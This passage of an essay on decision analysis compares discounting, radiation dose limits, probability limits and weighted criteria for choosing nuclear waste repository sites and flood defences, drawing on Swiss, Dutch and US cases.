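One reply is that nobody has to discount distant harm this way. None of the three reasons for the UK's old rate (growing wealth, impatience and the risk of catastrophe) is very convincing over a million years.

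Growth cannot continue at 2% for that long, because people would end up 10⁸⁶⁰⁰ times richer than today. If growth stops after a few thousand years, or reverses, there is no reason to assume that people in the distant future could easily afford a loss.

Impatience is a weak reason to give other people's deaths less weight the later they happen, even if it describes how people manage their own money. The economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

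The risk of catastrophe is a better reason, since a repository can't harm anyone if nobody is left. But the estimate of extinction risk has to be realistic, and over such a long time the result is extremely sensitive to it. If the chance that humanity dies out were one in a million each year, a loss in a million years would shrink only by a factor of 2.7, compared with a factor of about 10⁴³ if the chance were one in ten thousand.

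Without discounting, a harm valued at $1,000 a year that lasted for a million years would count as $1 billion. People alive today could then owe almost any sacrifice to the far larger number who may come after them. A very low rate avoids both extremes, but the evidence doesn't favour one very low rate over another, and the choice of site could depend on which one is used.

Ranking the regions by −p_F avoids this dispute as long as exposure would happen at about the same time in every region. Discounting then multiplies the failure cost by the same factor everywhere, so neither the factor nor c_F affects the ranking. The discount rate matters only when an analyst compares distant harm with present costs or with harm at a different date.

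### Radiation doses and what they are worth

The probability of exposure doesn't show how many people would be harmed, or how badly. Radiation doses are a better guide to how badly. ENSI sets limits on risk and also allows the closed repository to add at most 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) a year to a person's dose. The safety report compares this dose limit with the average of about 6 mSv a year that people in Switzerland receive from all sources. A return flight from Frankfurt to New York gives a passenger about 0.1 mSv.

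Nagra calculates the dose to an average person in the most affected group, and makes pessimistic assumptions wherever it can't rule something out. For example, it assumes that radioactive material that reaches the deep groundwater gets to the surface without further delay or dilution. The calculated doses are far below the limit in all three regions. Nagra also analysed what would happen if rivers or glaciers did expose the repository, and compared the results with ENSI's criteria.

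A dose limit therefore takes severity into account. An exposed repository that gave people 0.01 mSv a year would pass and one that gave them 10 mSv would fail, although both would count equally in −p_F. But a limit is poor at ranking options that all pass. In an earlier stage of the Swiss search, the calculated doses for six regions were all below 0.01 mSv a year, and Nagra rated the regions as equally safe on this measure. The latest calculations again showed no difference that mattered, so the choice depended on the other criteria, including erosion.

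An analyst could multiply the probability of exposure by the dose that would follow, which gives the utility u = −p_F · D, where D is the dose. If D is the same in every region, the ranking is the same as before. If D differs between regions, this utility would avoid the error in the two-site example without using money.

A limit on the dose per person also does not account for how many people are exposed. Collective dose does, because it is the sum of the doses to everyone affected. In the United States it is usually measured in person-rem. One rem is 10 mSv, so 1,000 people who each receive 0.1 mSv have a collective dose of 10 person-rem.

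The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a price on each person-rem when it assesses the costs and benefits of new safety rules. In 2022 it raised the price from $2,000, the figure it had used since 1995, to $5,200. The NRC multiplies a value of a statistical life of $9.0 million by the estimated harm to health from one person-rem, which it treats as equivalent to 0.00058 deaths, and rounds the result. With the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation now uses, the same calculation would give about $8,200.

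At the NRC's price, a dose of 0.1 mSv a year would count as a loss of $52,000 a year if 1,000 people each received it and $52 million a year if a million did, although both cases would just meet the Swiss limit.

The price is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. In May 2025 the US president ordered the NRC to reconsider relying on this assumption. If the NRC concluded that very small doses do less harm than the assumption implies, the price of those doses would fall, possibly to zero.

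The NRC puts a price on radiation exposure, but that doesn't mean a price would be useful for a Swiss repository. To apply one, an analyst would need to estimate how many people will live near the site in several hundred thousand years, what they will eat and drink, and whether they will recognise the danger, and then choose a discount rate. These estimates and the discount rate would be far less certain than the ranking of the regions, and they wouldn't change that ranking if severity is roughly equal across the regions.

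### The licence review

Nagra first applied for the licence in November 2024. Federal offices then asked for changes, and Nagra submitted a revised application on 19 June 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nagra publishes license applications for Swiss geologic repository* (2025). BFE (2025), the Swiss energy office, describes some of the requests. ENSI wanted to know how the repository would behave if filled to maximum capacity, and the environment office wanted more evidence that it would not endanger thermal springs.

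ENSI then began to review the substance of the application. It calls this a demanding examination that will take several years (ENSI, 2026). An official group of geological experts, the EGT, is also examining the application and planned to complete its opinion in 2026, according to its annual report (*Jahresbericht 2025*, 2026). The energy office originally expected ENSI and the nuclear safety commission to finish by 2027.

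That schedule no longer holds. *Fehlende Dokumente* (Hagen, 2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that the procedure needs further documents and that the licence will be at least a year late. In a press release, *Prüfung für geplantes Atommüll-Lager verlängert* (Anliker, 2026), Greenpeace argues that the delay shows how many safety questions are still open. A request for documents is weak evidence of that, since it may concern safety or only how Nagra has explained its work. It does mean that the regulator has not yet confirmed Nagra's case for the site, including its assessment of erosion.

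Greenpeace also points out that Nördlich Lägern has room only for the waste from Switzerland's existing nuclear plants. The government and parliament want to allow new plants. If anyone builds them, Greenpeace expects the search for a repository site to start again, with no region ruled out.

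## Weighing safety against cost without pricing failure

If options differ in price, ranking them by −p_F always favours the safest one, even if it costs an extra €100 million and only lowers the failure probability from 0.00101 to 0.001. An authority that wants to avoid such spending has to judge how much safety is worth paying for. It can do so without stating a failure cost in money if it expresses action costs as fractions of the failure cost, sets a limit on p_F, or weights several criteria. A reader can usually still work out from any of these what price the authority has put on failure.

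### Counting failure as 1

Di Francesco, Langtry and colleagues (2023), in *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures*, set the failure cost to 1 and state every other cost as a fraction of it. A digital twin is a computer model of a real structure that helps its owner make decisions. Their example is a joint in a railway bridge whose parts may be misaligned, and the owner is planning the next yearly maintenance:

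| Action | p_F | Action cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0357 | 0 | 0.0357 |
| Strengthen the joint | 0.0101 | 0.035 | 0.0451 |
| Run fewer trains | 0.0271 | 0.050 | 0.0771 |
| Replace the misaligned part | 0.0000 | 0.085 | 0.0850 |

By −p_F alone, the owner should replace the part. With the costs included, doing nothing is best.

That result depends on the value 0.035, which means that one failure is as bad as paying for about 29 repairs. Strengthening the joint lowers p_F by 0.0256, so it is worth doing if a failure is worse than 39 repairs. If a failure is worse than 141 repairs, replacement is the best choice. An engineer may find it easier to say whether a failure is worse than 39 repairs than to price it in euros, and the answer doesn't change with inflation or currency.

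But anyone who knows what a repair costs can turn the ratio into a price for failure. At €35,000 per repair, a failure would be priced at €1 million, less than a tenth of what the US Department of Transportation uses for a single death. On a passenger line, that price could be right only if a failure at this joint very rarely killed anyone. Di Francesco and colleagues chose their costs to be representative, so the table doesn't show what the owner of a real bridge should do.

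Setting failure to 1 also gives each structure its own unit, so an owner can't use the fractions to compare a footbridge with a motorway bridge. The dike and bridge engineers' 100-point scales have the same weakness.

The best action also depends on the planning period. Di Francesco and colleagues find that doing nothing is best when they consider one year alone, but that strengthening the joint in the first two years is best when they plan three yearly maintenance windows together.

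### A limit on the failure probability

An authority can instead set a maximum p_F and buy the cheapest option that meets it. Nobody has to argue about the price of a life in each project, and inspectors can check whether a structure complies. In the Netherlands, flood defences have had to pass such a test every six years since 1996.

The limit still implies a failure cost, namely the one for which the chosen level of safety would have the lowest expected cost. Write c_a(p) for the cheapest way to reach a failure probability p. The total, c_a(p) + p · c_F, is lowest where its slope is zero, so

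c_F = −dc_a/dp.

In words, the implied failure cost is what the last small reduction in p cost, divided by the size of that reduction.

For a yearly probability, the expected losses recur and need discounting. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* gives the total as I(p) + p · D/r, where I is the investment, D the damage and r the discount rate. The implied damage is then −r · dI/dp. On van Dantzig's dike, each metre costs k and lowers the flood probability exponentially at a rate α, so dI/dp is −k/(αp). With V for the damage and δ for the discount rate, now written as 0.02 instead of 2 per cent,

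V = kδ/(αp).

With k = 42 million guilders and α = 2.6, the old legal limit of 1 in 10,000 a year implies

V = 42 million × 0.02 / (2.6 × 0.0001) = 3.2 billion guilders.

Van Dantzig valued the goods alone behind the dike at 10 billion guilders. At that value, a dike that just meets the limit is 1.40 metres higher than the old one, while the optimal dike is 1.83 metres higher. The lower dike saves 18 million guilders in building costs but adds 34 million in discounted losses.

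An implied failure cost is only as reliable as the failure probability used to calculate it. The Delta Commission expected a flood probability 12.5 times lower, which implies a failure cost of 40 billion guilders, so the politicians didn't necessarily undervalue Central Holland.

When there are only a few options, a limit on failure probability implies a range for how bad a failure is rather than a single value. For the railway joint, a limit of 0.02 would lead the owner to choose the repair, which has the lowest expected cost if a failure is as bad as 39 to 141 repairs.

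### The Dutch flood standards

If raising a dike costs twice as much per metre in one area as in another, setting the same limit for both implies that a failure would cost twice as much in the first area. The old Dutch standards mostly did not reflect such differences in dike costs. According to Kind, in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, the Delta Commission weighed costs against benefits only for Central Holland. It set the other coastal limits by comparing potential damage, without considering dike costs. For the rivers, a committee in 1993 considered only limits of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250 a year, because it gave great weight to the environmental damage that dike works had caused.

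New standards replaced these in 2017. They limit the yearly failure probability of each dike segment, whereas the old ones referred to water levels (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025, *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*). The government based the new standards on an economic optimum, the risk of an individual dying, and the risk of many people dying at once. The limit for individuals is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, anywhere in the protected area.

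Which requirement decides the standard depends on how much there is to damage and how deadly a flood would be. Suppose it costs €10 million to divide a dike's flood probability by e (about 2.7), the discount rate is 3%, and a flood would kill 1% of the people living there, after allowing for evacuation:

| | Rural polder | City |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in a flood | €100 million | €10 billion |
| Economic optimum | 1 in 333 | 1 in 33,000 |
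| Limit for individual risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stricter requirement | Individual risk | Economic optimum |

The two requirements give the same standard when flood damage is €300 million. Below that, the limit on individual risk sets the standard, and residents of the polder get more protection than expected cost alone would justify. Their standard is the one expected cost would give if a flood there cost €300 million, three times the estimate. Above €300 million, the economic optimum sets the standard. The threshold is higher for deadlier floods. If 3% of residents would die, the limit on individual risk would set the standard for damage up to €900 million.

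In the calculation that supplied the economic side, Kind found that protection should become stricter mainly along the Rhine and the Meuse, while many coastal limits already seemed relatively strict. The results did not support the second Delta Committee's 2008 advice to make every limit at least ten times stricter.

A fixed limit also has to account for a flood probability that rises between one raising of the dike and the next. Kind sets the limit at the "middle probability", which lies between the level just after the dike is raised and the highest level worth tolerating. The flood probability passes this limit about twenty years before the next raising is due, which is roughly how long large projects take. Exceeding the limit is then a signal to start planning, and politicians have to accept that some dikes will exceed it for years.

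The worst fault of the legal limit on flood probability is that it does not account for measures that make a flood less harmful. A dike with a clay core breaches more slowly than one with a sand core, and the breach is narrower, so less water gets in. If the clay halves the damage, the optimal flood probability doubles and a lower dike is enough, but the legal limit stays the same. Den Heijer and colleagues warn that authorities tend to drop such measures or never consider them. They propose recalculating the limit for each proposed design with an updated version of van Dantzig's formula. For 73 dike segments, the formula's results agree well with the economic optima behind the 2017 standards.

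### Several criteria with weights

Some decisions involve more than a failure probability and a price. In 1986 the US Department of Energy had to choose three of five candidate nuclear waste repository sites for detailed study. This would include underground tests that could cost up to $1 billion per site, according to *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987).

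The method, set out in the Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985), scores each site on each criterion, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up:

U = w₁ · U₁ + w₂ · U₂ + … + wₙ · Uₙ.

The simplest way to set the weights is to ask people to divide 100 points among the criteria by importance. The department considered this inaccurate and preferred to ask which combinations of outcomes people find equally good. If someone thinks one more death is as bad as $4 million of extra cost, that fixes the ratio between the weights on deaths and cost.

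The Department of Energy (1986) used 14 criteria for the period before the repository closes. Eight count deaths, separating workers from the public, the repository from transport, and radiation from other causes. The rest cover scenery, historic sites, wildlife, local communities, and the costs of the repository and of transport. Four senior managers supplied the weights:

| Impact | Counts as much as |
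|---|---|
| One worker's death | $1 million |
| One death among the public | $4 million |
| Worst level of harm to scenery | $100 million |
| Worst level of harm to wildlife | $30 million |
| Worst level of harm to historic sites | $20 million |
| Worst level of disruption to local communities | $500 million |

When money is one of the criteria, the weight given to any other criterion puts a price on it. The method lets anyone see these prices and change them.

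The results, in millions of dollars, were:

| Site | Deaths | Environment and communities | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

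Costs differ by up to $5.45 billion between sites, while everything else combined differs by only $158 million, so ranking the sites by total gives the same order as ranking them by cost. Without the costs, Hanford moves from last place to first. The department attributes this to earlier screening, which had removed sites that did badly on safety or the environment but had not considered cost.

The department multiplied the prices it put on deaths by 25, to $100 million for a member of the public, and the order of the sites stayed the same. Richton would overtake Yucca Mountain only if the prices were about 60 times higher. The repository cost estimates matter more, since each could be wrong by 35% in either direction. If Hanford's repository cost 35% less than estimated and the others cost as much as estimated, Hanford would move slightly ahead of Richton.

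Safety after closure had two criteria, for radioactive releases in the first 10,000 years and in the following 90,000. The siting rules gave this period the most importance, yet it barely affected the ranking because all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100. Even with 99% of the weight on the period after closure, Yucca Mountain stayed first. That weight would mean accepting more than 350 cancer deaths before closure to avoid one afterwards. A weight is therefore a poor measure of importance unless one also knows the range of outcomes it applies to.

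The ranking was less stable under pessimistic assumptions about releases. Under those assumptions, Yucca Mountain lost first place if deaths after closure counted at least as much as deaths before closure, and dropped out of the top three if they counted about twice as much.

### The decision and its critics

*WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), in The Radioactive Exchange, reported that the Energy Secretary announced Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford as the three sites on 28 May 1986. They included the fifth-ranked site but not the second. In its *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986), the Department of Energy acknowledged that costs controlled the ranking, but set them aside because they were preliminary and the siting rules gave them little importance. It also noted that the three sites have three different types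 of rock, which guards against a flaw common to one type.

By the managers' own weights, Hanford's advantage over Richton before closure on criteria other than cost was worth $61 million, but a repository at Hanford would cost $4.4 billion more. Ignoring such a difference comes close to choosing by −p_F regardless of cost. The department argues that it was choosing sites to study, not to build on, and that each would cost about the same to study.

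Hanford came out ahead of Richton because a repository there would do less harm to scenery and local communities, even though it was expected to cause more deaths. The estimates add up to about 72 expected deaths before closure at Hanford and 39 at Richton, most of them in ordinary accidents. The analysis valued the disruption expected around Richton at $100 million, the same as 25 deaths among the public. A merit of the method is that a reader who finds this too high can lower the weight and see Hanford fall behind.

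Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987), in *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, thought the analysis was well done but doubted some of its probabilities, scales and trade-offs. They called the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing". Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, objected that the department had never analysed which set of three sites to study. He found that one other set was better by the equivalent of $100 million to $400 million, and that studying sites one after another would have saved $1.7 billion to $2 billion.

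The weights also depended on who made the value judgements. Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, kept the department's ratings of the sites but took the value judgements from 15 students. For the period before closure, Richton came first, Deaf Smith second and Yucca Mountain third, and cost no longer dominated. Only three students judged each criterion, so the new order is weak evidence for ranking the sites, but it shows that the managers' ranking was not the only reasonable one.

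In December 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only site to study, apparently for political reasons and, according to Weiner and Quiggle, without any methodical analysis.

### One dike, three procedures

Suppose a water authority has three options for a dike:

| Option | p_F | Price | Wetland lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0.010 | €0 | 0 hectares |
| Raise it with clay | 0.002 | €3 million | 10 hectares |
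| Build a steel wall | 0.0005 | €8 million | 0 hectares |

The choice depends on the judgement the authority makes:

| Procedure | Judgement | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure counts as 1 | A breach is as bad as spending €1 billion | Clay |
| Probability limit | p_F of at most 0.005 | Clay |
| Probability limit | p_F of at most 0.001 | Steel |
| Weighted criteria | Breach as above; a hectare is worth €200,000 | Clay |
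| Weighted criteria | Breach as above; a hectare is worth €500,000 | Steel |

Leaving wetland aside, clay has the lowest expected cost if a breach is as bad as spending between €375 million and €3.3 billion. Any limit from 0.002 up to just below 0.010 also leads to clay, so people who disagree widely about the harm of a breach can still agree on the dike. A limit of 0.001 implies that a breach is worse than spending €3.3 billion.

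The wetland changes the choice if a hectare is worth more than €350,000. The authority should include the wetland, but it can do so either with weighted criteria or by counting failure as 1 and adding the wetland to the action cost. Both methods give the same answer.

A probability limit differs more fundamentally, because it doesn't depend on prices. If the steel wall cost €30 million, a limit of 0.001 would still require it, and the implied cost of a breach would rise to at least €18 billion. The limit would also give no reason to buy a €500,000 evacuation plan that halved the harm from a breach. With failure counted as 1, adding the plan to the clay dike lowers the total from 0.005 to 0.0045, so the authority should buy it.

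Weighted criteria can go wrong if the authority sets the weights by importance alone. Suppose it gives 50 points to safety, 40 to price and 10 to wetland, and scores each option on a scale from the worst to the best on the list. Clay gets 67 points, steel gets 60 and leaving the dike as it is gets 50. Then somebody adds a concrete wall that is exactly as safe as the steel one and costs €16 million. Nobody would choose the concrete wall, but adding it puts steel ahead of clay, by 80 points to 75.

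The concrete wall has doubled the range of prices, so each euro counts for half as many points as before. The implied cost of a breach has risen from about €1.05 billion to €2.1 billion, and the implied value of a hectare from €200,000 to €400,000, although nobody changed their mind about either. If the authority had fixed what a breach and a hectare were worth in euros, the concrete wall would have made no difference.
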